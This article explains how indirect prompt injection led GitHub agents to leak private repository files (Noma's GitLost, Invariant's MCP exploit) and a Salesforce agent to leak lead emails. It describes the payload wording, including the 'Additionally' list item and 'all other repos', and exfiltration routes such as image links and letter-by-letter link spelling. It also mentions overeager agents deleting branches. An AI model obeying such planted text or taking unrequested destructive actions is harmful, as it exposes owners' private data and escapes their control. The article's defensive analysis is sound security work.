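# Content inspection versus separating private reads from public writes in an AI agent session

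## How an agent session works, and how one published a private file

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software tools, so that its text output can open a file, run a search or post a comment. Organisations use agents to handle support requests, bug reports and other material from outside, much of it written by strangers. To be useful, the agent usually also needs access to internal systems, and it often has to reply in public. A stranger who writes to such an agent may be able to persuade it to publish something its owner meant to keep private.

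In July 2026 the security company Noma Security published *GitLost*, Levi's account of a small example on GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code. A polite message in a public repository led an AI agent to reply with the contents of a file from a private repository. The file was trivial, and Noma owned both repositories. The case is still useful because Noma left the message and the record of the run public, so an outsider can follow most of what happened step by step.

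### The parts of a session

A language model only takes in text and produces more text. An ordinary program runs the rest of the agent session. It gives the model instructions from whoever operates the agent, a list of available tools, and the task. The model then writes either an answer or a *tool call*, a short piece of structured text containing a tool's name and settings. A call to read a file, for example, includes the repository and the file name. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the text so far, and gives all of it back to the model, which writes an answer or another call. This repeats until the model makes no more calls. The text the model receives at each step is its *context*.

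The model has no authority of its own, so when an agent fetches a file from GitHub, the surrounding software sends a credential with the request. This is typically a token, a string of characters that GitHub accepts in place of a password. Each token has a scope, which defines the repositories it gives access to and what its holder may do there. GitHub checks that the request falls within the scope, but doesn't check why the model made it or whose words prompted it.

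An *agent session* is one run of a model with its tools. Everything the model reads during a session shares one context and one set of permissions. A *private read* is a tool call that brings data the public isn't allowed to see into the session. A *public write path* is any permitted action whose result outsiders can read, such as posting a comment on a public web page. *Exfiltration* means moving private data to a place where an attacker can read it.

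A GitHub repository holds a project's files, and its owner can make it public or private. A public repository normally has a list of *issues*, discussion threads in which anyone with a GitHub account can report a fault or ask for a change. GitHub's automation system, GitHub Actions, runs jobs when something happens in a repository. In February 2026 GitHub began previewing GitHub Agentic Workflows, which put an AI agent inside such a job. A developer describes in ordinary English what the agent should do with, for instance, a new issue, and the agent reads the issue and decides how to carry out the instructions.

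An agent with that job has to read what strangers write. *GitInject* (2026), a paper on attacks against agents in software pipelines, lists some of what goes into the context: issue bodies from anonymous users, descriptions of code changes proposed by outside contributors, comments in other people's code, and web pages. The agent also holds a token for the repository and can post comments. In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison called this combination the *lethal trifecta*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside, all in one agent.

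GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), an account of the product's security design published four months before GitLost, describes how a manipulated agent could collect secrets and then post them in public issues and comments.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The model can't reliably ignore the stranger because everything in its context, including the operator's instructions and the stranger's issue, reaches it as a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the operator's part more weight. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the extra weight is a learned tendency, not a rule that a computer enforces. A sentence in the issue can still influence the next tool call in the same way as a sentence from the operator.

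Noma and much of the press compare the problem to SQL injection, an old weakness of web applications. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Careless programmers built their queries by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of a command, so a visitor who typed a quotation mark followed by his own command could get the database to run it. The fix was to send the command and the input separately. The database first parses the command with a placeholder for the input, so the input it receives afterward can't change the command.

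The comparison with SQL injection describes the problem well but is rather misleading about the fix. In SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, Levi himself pointed out that natural language, unlike SQL, has no clean syntactic line between data and instructions. A reader comment in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) adds that a visitor's name in a database query is only data, and the programmer's mistake is to let it act as something else, whereas the operator of an agent *wants* the user's text to act as an instruction. For an agent that answers issues, this seems right. If somebody writes that the login page is broken and asks which file controls it, the agent should look up that file because of what the sentence says. An agent that treated every issue as inert text would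 be safe and could still count the issues or sort them by length, but it could not answer them.

In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in content that an agent will read while doing someone else's task. (A "prompt" is the text that a model receives.) The part of the attacker's text that asks for the harmful action is the *payload*. The attacker doesn't need an account on the agent's system or a conversation with the agent, only a place to put text that the agent will read.

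Injection attempts also happen outside demonstrations. Microsoft (2026) began its own research after observing them in public repositories whose AI workflows came from several vendors. Microsoft then worked out a case in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude Code could read a system file containing the running process's settings, including the workflow's key for Anthropic's service. Anthropic responded by blocking access to such sensitive files. That fix does not apply to GitLost, in which the agent read a repository file with a tool meant for reading repository files.

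### The confused deputy

The underlying fault is older than language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an incident on a commercial computer system that many customers shared. The system had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Its operators had given the compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could record statistics about its own use, but that directory also held the billing records. Customers could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

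Hardy called the compiler a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The compiler and the permission system both worked as designed, but the compiler acted for both the operators and the customer, and nothing recorded whose authority it was using when it opened a file. Hardy proposed that each request carry its own permission. A customer who wants output written to a file would then have to supply the right to write there along with the file's name, and he has no such right for the billing file.

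An agent that answers public issues with an organisation's token is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. A stranger can name a private repository, and the agent can open it with authority the stranger lacks. MCP Directory's *GitLost*, a walk-through of the case, quotes a Hacker News commenter who reached roughly the same conclusion as Hardy. The commenter argued that a site should treat the agent as another way for the user to operate it, like a web form, and give the agent no permission that the user doesn't have.

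The analogy is imperfect because Hardy's compiler ran fixed code, so an engineer could have found the line that opened the output file and put a check in front of it. A model's tool calls depend on the wording of everything in its context, and no single line in the model corresponds to the decision to open a file that a stranger chose. Checks therefore have to be placed on the text or on the agent's authority.

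### What Noma set up

According to Levi, the vulnerable workflow started when someone assigned an issue to a particular person. It read the issue's title and body and could post a comment in reply. It also had read access to other repositories, public and private, in the same organisation.

The workflow's own settings do not grant the last property. MCP Directory reproduces the opening block of the configuration file, which lets the workflow read the repository's contents, issues and proposed changes, and limits its writing to one comment. Those read permissions cover only poc, the public repository that contains the workflow, and not testlocal, the private repository whose file ended up in the comment.

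The agent read the private file using a second credential. It reached GitHub through a tool server, a separate program that lets the model perform operations such as reading a file or listing issues. The server follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, and takes its token from its own setting. Commenters on Noma's page concluded that the researchers had manually created a personal access token with private repositories in its scope and supplied it to the workflow. MCP Directory, a site about MCP, accepts that reading, which is consistent with the workflow file. The reading also started an argument over whether GitHub had a vulnerability at all.

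The rest of the configuration was fairly strict. The tool server ran in read-only mode, so the agent could not have altered anything in testlocal. The compiled file also has a setting that lists the repositories the server may read, but it takes the list from a variable whose value does not appear in the portion MCP Directory quotes. Since the read succeeded, that value must have allowed the server to read testlocal.

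The agent could write only through *safe outputs*, a GitHub mechanism in which the agent proposes a write and a separate job checks it and carries it out. The rule for this session allowed the agent only to add a comment. MCP Directory points out that the rule did not restrict what the comment could contain, though GitHub also runs a detection stage over what the agent proposes to post.

The whole set-up was Noma's. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the company used its own repositories and attacked no real organisation. GitLost therefore shows that a workflow with this configuration can leak, but not how many organisations run one. MCP Directory guesses that the number is more than zero, because one broad token is much more convenient than many narrow ones.

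### The message and the reply

The issue Noma wrote reads like a hurried note from a colleague, and it is signed by a vice-president of sales whom Noma made up. It opens with a greeting and a remark about a meeting that went well, followed by a numbered list of three points still waiting for an answer. In the first, the writer asks for the login page to be changed from green to a mixture of yellow and red. In the second, he asks what is in the poc repository's README, the file that introduces a project. The third begins with "Additionally" and is a request for the contents of the README in testlocal.

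In the wording that MCP Directory reproduces, the payload is in plain view, although InfoQ writes of concealed instructions and other accounts describe the commands as hidden or buried in the text. Attackers have been known to use invisible characters or text in the background colour, but this payload is the last item in a list of three, in the same plain English as the other two. Any human reader would see it but might not see anything wrong with it, because the second and third items are practically the same question. The difference is that poc is public and testlocal is private, which the issue does not mention.

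With the issue in place, the session went roughly as follows:

1. The assignment of the issue started the workflow, and the text of the issue entered the model's context along with the operator's instructions.
2. The model called the file-reading tool for the README in poc, which anybody could have read anyway.
3. It called the tool again for the README in testlocal. This was the private read. The token covered that repository, so the file came back and joined the context.
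4. The model drafted a reply to all three items and proposed it as a comment. The safe-outputs job posted the comment under the public issue.

Every step was authorized. The workflow was allowed to start, the token was valid for testlocal, and the configuration permitted comments as the only kind of write. The leak happened because the second read and the comment took place in the same session, where a stranger's text in the context connected them.

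The accounts differ on how the run began. Levi writes that a GitHub automation assigned the issue, while according to MCP Directory the researchers assigned it themselves. (Both could be true, if the automation was Noma's.) The configuration file does not settle the question, and it allows a third possibility, that someone started the workflow by hand. A stranger can open an issue on a public repository, but assigning it or starting a workflow manually requires rights in the repository that he lacks. With a workflow like this one, an attacker therefore depends on the organisation to assign the issue. Levi's statement that the attacker only had to open an issue and wait includes waiting for that assignment. Levi adds that the attack also worked with other triggers. If a workflow started as soon as an issue opened, the attacker would not have to wait.

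The sources also differ on how many repositories were targeted, though this doesn't affect the result. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the same run also targeted a third repository, which was public and had no README. The issue text in MCP Directory names only two.

The leaked README contained only a heading with the private repository's name and one line, "Developer test local". The agent's comment included this under its third point and ended with a friendly offer of further help. The file held no password, key, customer name, or anything else that looks like a secret, so someone who saw the comment without knowing which repositories were private would have had no reason to object.

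A harmless file is the responsible choice for a demonstration, but it limits what the demonstration proves. The route from a private repository to a public comment was open, and the token would have worked for any file within its scope. The model posted a two-line README, but it might have refused to post a page of database passwords, which the published run did not test. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive whom InfoQ quotes, advises organisations to treat everything in an agent's private repositories as "one well-crafted issue away from public". That is a sensible planning assumption, but it goes well beyond what one run with one test file can show.

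### What "Additionally" did

Most of the coverage focused on a single word, "Additionally". Levi writes that GitHub had guardrails against this sort of leak, that he tried the attack repeatedly in different wordings, and that adding "Additionally" caused the model to reframe its output instead of refusing. Expert Insights reports that the agent refused the request when it stood alone but complied when the same request followed "Additionally", apparently because the request then read as the continuation of a task already under way.

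This may well be what happened, since a request plausibly draws less suspicion as the third item of a routine list than it does by itself. But the evidence for the word's effect is thin. It comes from one company, Noma, which sells security products for AI agents and so has an interest in the result. Noma published one successful run and gave no success rate for either the wording that worked or those that failed. Language models' output usually depends partly on chance, so a model may refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. To show that one word made the difference, a tester would have to run both versions many times, with everything else held fixed, and compare the counts. The successful issue is number 153 in its repository. GitHub numbers issues and proposed changes in a single series, so many items came before it, and some of them may be failed attempts.

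It is also unclear which model refused. Expert Insights names GitHub Copilot, GitHub's own assistant, for both the refusal and the run that leaked, but the configuration file that MCP Directory reproduces selects Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic. The file is the better evidence for the run that leaked, although MCP Directory quoted it in July, after the event, and files in a repository can change. If the refusals came from Copilot and the leak from Claude, the model changed as well as the word, and the word may explain little of the difference in outcome.

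The accounts also disagree about what failed. Levi writes that the model reframed its output "rather than refuse it", which suggests that the failure was in the model's trained tendency to refuse. MCP Directory places the failure in GitHub's separate detection stage, which it says misclassified the request as a normal follow-on task. The two failures would need different fixes, and Levi's word "guardrails" covers both. The comment appeared in public, so neither safeguard stopped it, whether or not the word "Additionally" played a part.

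The proposals for preventing a repeat fall into two groups. *Content inspection* checks the wording of an input or output to decide whether to let it through. In Noma's run, it would have had to block the third item on the way in or the README on the way out. *Architectural separation* arranges sessions, credentials and data flows so that private data cannot reach a public write path, regardless of wording. In Noma's run, a session answering a public issue would have had no token for testlocal.

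## The case for inspecting content

Content inspection allows one agent session to keep both its private reads and its public write path. Its defenders value this because much of an agent's usefulness comes from combining sources. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes unattended jobs run by Martin Emde, who works on developer tools at one of Anthropic's customers. The jobs compile daily notes from GitHub, the chat service Slack and the task tracker Jira, which an agent confined to one of the three could not do. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) argues that forbidding agents to write would reduce them to advisers, and that requiring a person to approve each write would create a bottleneck.

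Inspection also needs little redesign. A filter sits between the model and its tools, so the organisation can leave its repositories and tokens as they are. Isolation takes more upkeep. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering account from Anthropic, John Hughes calls the sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what tools can reach) for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, safe but high-maintenance. Someone has to configure each new capability, he writes, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

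Defenders of content inspection add that most attackers are weaker than the ones in security tests. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts raise their chance of detection. If so, a filter that recognises familiar tricks, such as a web page telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions, might stop many of the attacks agents meet in practice. However, this argument relies on reasoning about what attackers can do rather than a count of what they have tried.

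The last argument, and perhaps the best, is that inspection can stop harms that involve neither leaks nor attackers. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches (parallel versions of a project's code) after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to restructure a live database. In both cases the model was overeager and nobody had injected anything. A rule that keeps private data out of public comments would not have prevented either incident.

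### Where an inspector can read

Inspection can begin before the model receives the stranger's text. A *pattern rule* compares the text with a fixed description and changes or blocks whatever matches. GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the documentation for Agentic Workflows, lists the rules the product applies to issues and comments. They turn web-page tags into harmless parentheses, strip control characters, replace links to unapproved sites with "(redacted)" and cut off very long texts. Such rules take little computation and are predictable, and a programmer can test them. But they catch only what their author thought of, and Noma's plain-English issue matched none of the rules on GitHub's list.

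A *trained injection classifier* scores the same incoming text by how much it resembles an attempt to redirect an agent. Because the classifier learned from examples, it can catch a paraphrase that no fixed pattern covers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions Microsoft's version, Prompt Shields. Anthropic calls its version a probe and runs it on the files, web pages and command output that Claude Code reads. When the probe flags something, the model still receives the text, with a warning to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request. The classifier tends to miss requests that look like ordinary content, and even a correct warning works only if the model follows it.

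The model itself also inspects content, since its developer has trained it to decline instructions that arrive in the wrong place. It has more context than any outside filter, including the operator's task and everything it has read in the session. But the attacker's text is also part of that context, so it can influence how the model judges it. Levi's account of GitLost describes refusals followed by compliance, as one would expect from such a safeguard.

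After the model writes a tool call, a second model can review it before the surrounding program executes it. The second model checks whether the user authorised the action, rather than whether some text looks malicious. Its designers can keep the attacker's text out of its input, which removes the most direct way to manipulate it. Its typical error is to classify an action as authorised when the user did not authorise it.

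The last chance to inspect text is just before it leaves the session. *Output scanning* looks for strings formatted like passwords, keys or tokens, and for links to unapproved sites, because an attacker can have an agent put private data into a web address. Credentials usually have a recognisable format, but confidential prose doesn't, and neither did the README from testlocal.

### GitHub's pipeline

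GitHub Agentic Workflows use nearly all of these checks, along with restrictions that don't depend on wording. The agent has read-only permissions. To comment on an issue, it calls the safe-outputs tool, which writes the request to a file instead of posting it. After the agent has finished, a separate detection job downloads the file, any code changes the agent proposed, and the workflow's original prompt. The job passes these to another model, which by default runs on the same AI engine as the agent, and instructs it to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. The detection model can't write to GitHub. It returns only a pass or a fail, and a fail ends the workflow before any write.

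If the verdict is a pass, other jobs, which have write permission, process the request. According to GitHub's March account of the design, these jobs filter operations by type and number, moderate the content and remove secrets. For example, an author might allow at most three proposed code changes per run. The table separates the stages by what determines their outcome.

| Stage | What determines the outcome | Content inspection? |
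|---|---|---|
| Cleaning of incoming text | Patterns in the issue or comment | Yes |
| Read-only agent job | Permissions of the agent's token | No |
| Buffered writes | Nothing; every write waits | No |
| Threat detection | A model's judgment of the proposed output | Yes |
| Allowed types of action | The workflow's settings | No |
| Maximum number of actions | A count | No |
| Content moderation and link removal | Patterns in the output | Yes |
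| Secret removal | Patterns in the output | Yes |

The stages marked "No" work even if an attacker has complete control of the model. For example, an agent with permission to post one comment can't open fifty issues. But these stages don't restrict what a permitted comment contains, so in Noma's run only the inspection stages could have stopped the agent from posting the README.

Those stages had little relevant information. The detection model receives the buffered output, the code changes and the workflow's context, but not the live state of any repository, so it probably had no way of knowing that testlocal was private unless the workflow's instructions included that fact. GitHub lets authors add their own detection instructions, and its sample configuration includes one to look for references to internal web addresses. Authors can also attach outside scanners such as TruffleHog, which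 searches for credentials. An author who had foreseen GitLost could have instructed the detector to reject anything taken from another repository, but might also have issued a token with narrower access.

The first principle in GitHub's specification, "Security Through Architectural Separation", refers to separating the agent from the credentials for writing, not private reads from public writes. A manipulated agent can't use those credentials directly, but it can still put private text into a request that another job carries out, so private data can still reach the public comment. The specification lists nearly this case among its residual risks: an agent may produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content within configured limits". For that risk, GitHub recommends monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review, which mostly help after the comment is public.

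### How often attacks succeed in developers' tests

Most published evidence for inspection consists of attack success rates, the share of injection attempts that get a model to do what the attacker wants. These rates have fallen a lot in 2026, at least for some models. They depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets and which safeguards are running.

The widest comparison comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in attacking AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI testing, describe the competition behind its benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports results on a version of the benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked across several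 models. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. With 15 attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success was 1.0%. For Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, that chance was 9.2%, and for most others it was between 24% and 53%.

The July card includes results for OpenAI's models on an earlier version of the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.1% of the time against one attempt and 20.0% of the time against 15, almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time against 15 attempts in July and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks. Anthropic had also changed the test to let its general safety filters pass a request to an older model, so the newer attacks may not explain the whole increase.

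Gray Swan ran these tests, but Anthropic published the figures, including those for its competitors. The Claude models had no safeguards specific to prompt injection, so their results mainly measure trained refusal. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether its competitors' public services had such safeguards. VentureBeat credits Anthropic with breaking down its results by the kind of environment the agent works in, which VentureBeat says other developers don't do. The breakdown matters because Fable 5.1's overall 1.0% combines 4.1% for agents that operate a computer through its screen, 0.3% for coding, and no successful attacks on agents that use tools through text.

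Anthropic also reports on Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. In September, Gray Swan added a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models with extended reasoning on.

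| Model | Original attacker, no probes | Original attacker, probes on | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

In favour of inspecting content, the probes stopped more than three quarters of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, though only about a fifth against Sonnet 5. But an attacker with 200 attempts may need only one success, and the stronger Shade attacker achieved that against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios with the probes on. Anthropic considers this test far more permissive than reality because the attacker has practised on the same scenarios it faces. That seems right, but it also means the low figures elsewhere depend on the attacker being less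 well prepared.

In the Fable 5.1 test, every successful attack went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic's filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests passes anything it flags to Opus 4.8, which happened with about 64% of requests in this test. The filter therefore sent the agent's work to a model that was easier to manipulate. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

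The most impressive results come from web browsing. Anthropic built 110 test environments for Fable 5.1 and allowed ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. With Anthropic's full set of safeguards, which it calls auto mode, none did. The attacks had first worked against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so this result is weaker evidence about attackers who prepare against the current safeguards. Opus 5 had also reached zero in July, in a similar test with 129 environments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took its headline from that result, but also cites OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. Boris Cherny of Anthropic was more measured than the headline, writing in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces that Opus 5 is "very hard to prompt inject successfully".

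Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes, although Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented case of a second model judging an agent's actions. Claude Code originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic suspected that many had stopped reading them. In auto mode, a classifier handles approvals instead. Edits inside the project, file reads and searches run without review. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, go to the classifier first.

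The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because attackers' text arrives there. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to. The classifier never receives the file, but it receives a command the user didn't request, which sends passwords to an outsider.

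This works when the user's words and the stranger's words arrive separately, as they do when a developer types instructions into Claude Code. It would work less well if an issue-answering job pasted the stranger's text into the agent's instructions, because the request would then look authorised. Anthropic describes a similar problem when one agent delegates to another. The first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the user seems to have authorised everything the second agent does. Anthropic therefore added a check at the moment of delegation.

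Each action first goes through a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. Only if that check objects does the classifier look again, this time reasoning step by step. Anthropic published the error rates for both steps in March:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
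| 52 real cases of overeager behaviour | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through about three times as many dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this trade-off because constant interruptions would drive users back to approving everything or switching the checks off. It calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but that is about nine misses in 52 cases and could easily have come out several points higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

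False alarms cause fairly little disruption, because the agent receives the classifier's reason for blocking the action and can try another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user, or stops if no user is present.

By August Anthropic had made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

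The comparison probably favors the classifier somewhat, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where a destroyed database would not have harmed them, and developers may read more carefully when the code is their own. Still, real users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests by Anthropic's latest count, so the human reviewers whom auto mode replaces often don't review much.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also found weaknesses in the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the improvement was on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, which suggests that the company had done more than patch known examples.

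Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. But even with the extra safeguards off, the average success rate against the Claude models was only 0.09%. The test is therefore much stronger evidence for Anthropic's training than for auto mode, which had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. OpenAI had updated its review mode by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

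One of the August changes is directly relevant to leaks like GitLost. Before Claude Code sends code to a repository or proposes a change there, the classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Anthropic says it added this check because the same upload can be routine in one place and a leak in another. The classifier still makes a judgment, but it can now take into account the destination's status, which it couldn't determine from the text alone.

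Neither company presents its checks as a guarantee. GitHub describes its checks as layers, each of which limits the damage when another fails. Hughes writes that a classifier "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable", and he measures its value against what people would otherwise do. By that measure, auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had switched off all approvals but, he concedes, arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

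## The case for keeping private reads and public writes apart

If an inspector misses an attack, nothing leaks as long as the session has no private data to give away or no way to publish it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave this idea its best-known form. He wrote the post as a warning to people who connect their own tools to an assistant, but it contains an argument with four premises:

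1. A language model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is reading, so it may follow anybody's.
2. An attacker can get text into the session.
3. The session can read private data.
4. The session can send data to a place where the attacker can read it.

So the attacker can obtain the private data.

Premise 1 is about language models in general, and an agent builder can't do much about it. The other three premises, which make up the trifecta, depend on a particular agent's setup. The argument requires all four premises, so removing any one of those three capabilities blocks it.

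| Capability removed | Premise that becomes false | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading untrusted text | 2 | The agent reads only what employees write |
| Reading private data | 3 | The agent's token covers one public repository |
| Sending data out | 4 | The agent's replies go only to an employee |

GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, a guide to Agentic Workflows, gives a real example of keeping untrusted text out. Outsiders usually propose code changes from a *fork*, their own copy of the repository, and workflows that respond to proposed changes ignore forks by default. They recognise a fork by comparing the two repositories' ID numbers, which stay the same even if someone renames a repository.

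Filters and safety training mostly address premise 1 by making a model less likely to obey a stranger. But if some wording still succeeds, the premise is still true and the conclusion still follows.

An attacker who can obtain the data might still fail nearly every time. Willison wrote in 2025 that if a web page told the model to email the user's private data to a stranger, there was "a very good chance" that the model would do it. He is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying new wordings. If the attempts were independent, an attacker with a 5% chance each time would have a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. With a 1% chance each time, he would need about 100 attempts to do as well. Real attempts aren't independent, since similar wordings tend to fail together, but an attacker can also learn from his failures.

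The 95% figure is now rather dated. When Anthropic published its auto-mode results in August 2026, including the 720 failed injection attempts, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison replied, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He also described an attack that he didn't think auto mode could stop: a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper program sends all the data it can find to the attacker. Willison didn't report trying this, so it is a conjecture, but the agent would only be following what look like ordinary set-up instructions. He responded by looking harder for ways to run agents without access to anything harmful.

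### Which capability to remove

Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest capability to remove, and vendors have usually fixed such leaks by removing it. An earlier case, from September 2025, seems similar to GitLost. Levi and Noma attacked AgentForce, an AI agent from the business-software company Salesforce, by submitting a numbered list through a web form for sales enquiries. The list's third item began with "Additional" and asked for the email addresses of sales leads. They also told the agent to put the answer into the web address of an image, on a domain that Salesforce still trusted although its registration had expired. The researchers had registered the domain, so the email addresses ended up in their server's logs.

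Salesforce corrected its list of trusted domains and stopped the agent from producing links to any others. That fix works regardless of how the next attacker words his prompt. Levi used a very similar prompt on GitHub the following July, and it worked.

OpenAI took the same approach with Lockdown Mode, which began rolling out to personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. It limits outgoing network requests but doesn't try to keep injections out of what the model reads. Such a restriction has to cover every way data can leave, though. Claude's web tool would open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded the agent to spell out its user's details by following the links. Willison reports that Paul obtained the user's name, home city and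 employer before Anthropic closed the gap.

An agent that answers public issues must read what strangers write and reply in public, so the only capability left to remove is the private read.

### The GitHub MCP case

A little over a year before GitLost, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs got private data out of GitHub by nearly the same route. The company's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat program, to his GitHub account through GitHub's MCP server. The demonstration account had several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. The server worked through the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, so the agent had access to the private repositories too.

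The researchers filed an issue in the game's repository, which Willison reproduces in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. In it, they call the project amazing and regret that its author isn't better known. As a remedy, they suggest that the agent read the README of every repository the author has, add a chapter about him to the game's README, and list all the other repositories he is working on. They add that the author "does not care about privacy!" Willison considers "all other repos" the key phrase, because it includes the private ones without mentioning that they are private.

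The user then asked the model, Claude 4 Opus, to look at the game's open issues. The agent went through them until it reached the researchers' issue, read the private repositories, and opened a *pull request* (a proposed code change) in the public one, where anyone could read it. The pull request included the names of private repositories, including Jupiter Star, as well as the user's salary and his plan to move to South America.

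By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so a careful user could have prevented this. But Invariant Labs points out that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring the agent.

This was a single demonstration on the researchers' own test account, and a newer model might well refuse such a crude request. Invariant Labs also claims that many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss the attack, but it doesn't name them or give any numbers, and it sells its own security product. Its diagnosis of the leak is more convincing than its evidence about detectors. The GitHub server worked as its programmers intended, and heise online also attributes the leak to prompt injection rather than a server bug, so GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching the server's code.

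Invariant Labs proposed a rule limiting each session to one repository. The company's software compares the repository calls in a session and raises an error if two of them name different repositories or owners. In the demonstration, the agent named the Pacman repository when it fetched the issues. Its first attempt to read Jupiter Star would have broken the rule, so the private data would never have entered the context.

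The rule works whatever the issue says, because it depends only on the names in the tool calls. But it doesn't distinguish private repositories from public ones, so it would also stop an agent from comparing two public projects. It covers only the tools on its list, and whoever maintains the list has to add new ones.

### Meta's Rule of Two

In a Hacker News discussion of the Invariant case, the commenter miki123211 proposed a more general "cardinal rule of agent design". Under this rule, an agent may have access to at most two of these in one session: attacker-controlled data, sensitive information and a way to send data out.

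Five months later, Meta published a similar rule for developers. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is meant to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

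If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context, it must not run unsupervised. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to provide another reliable check.

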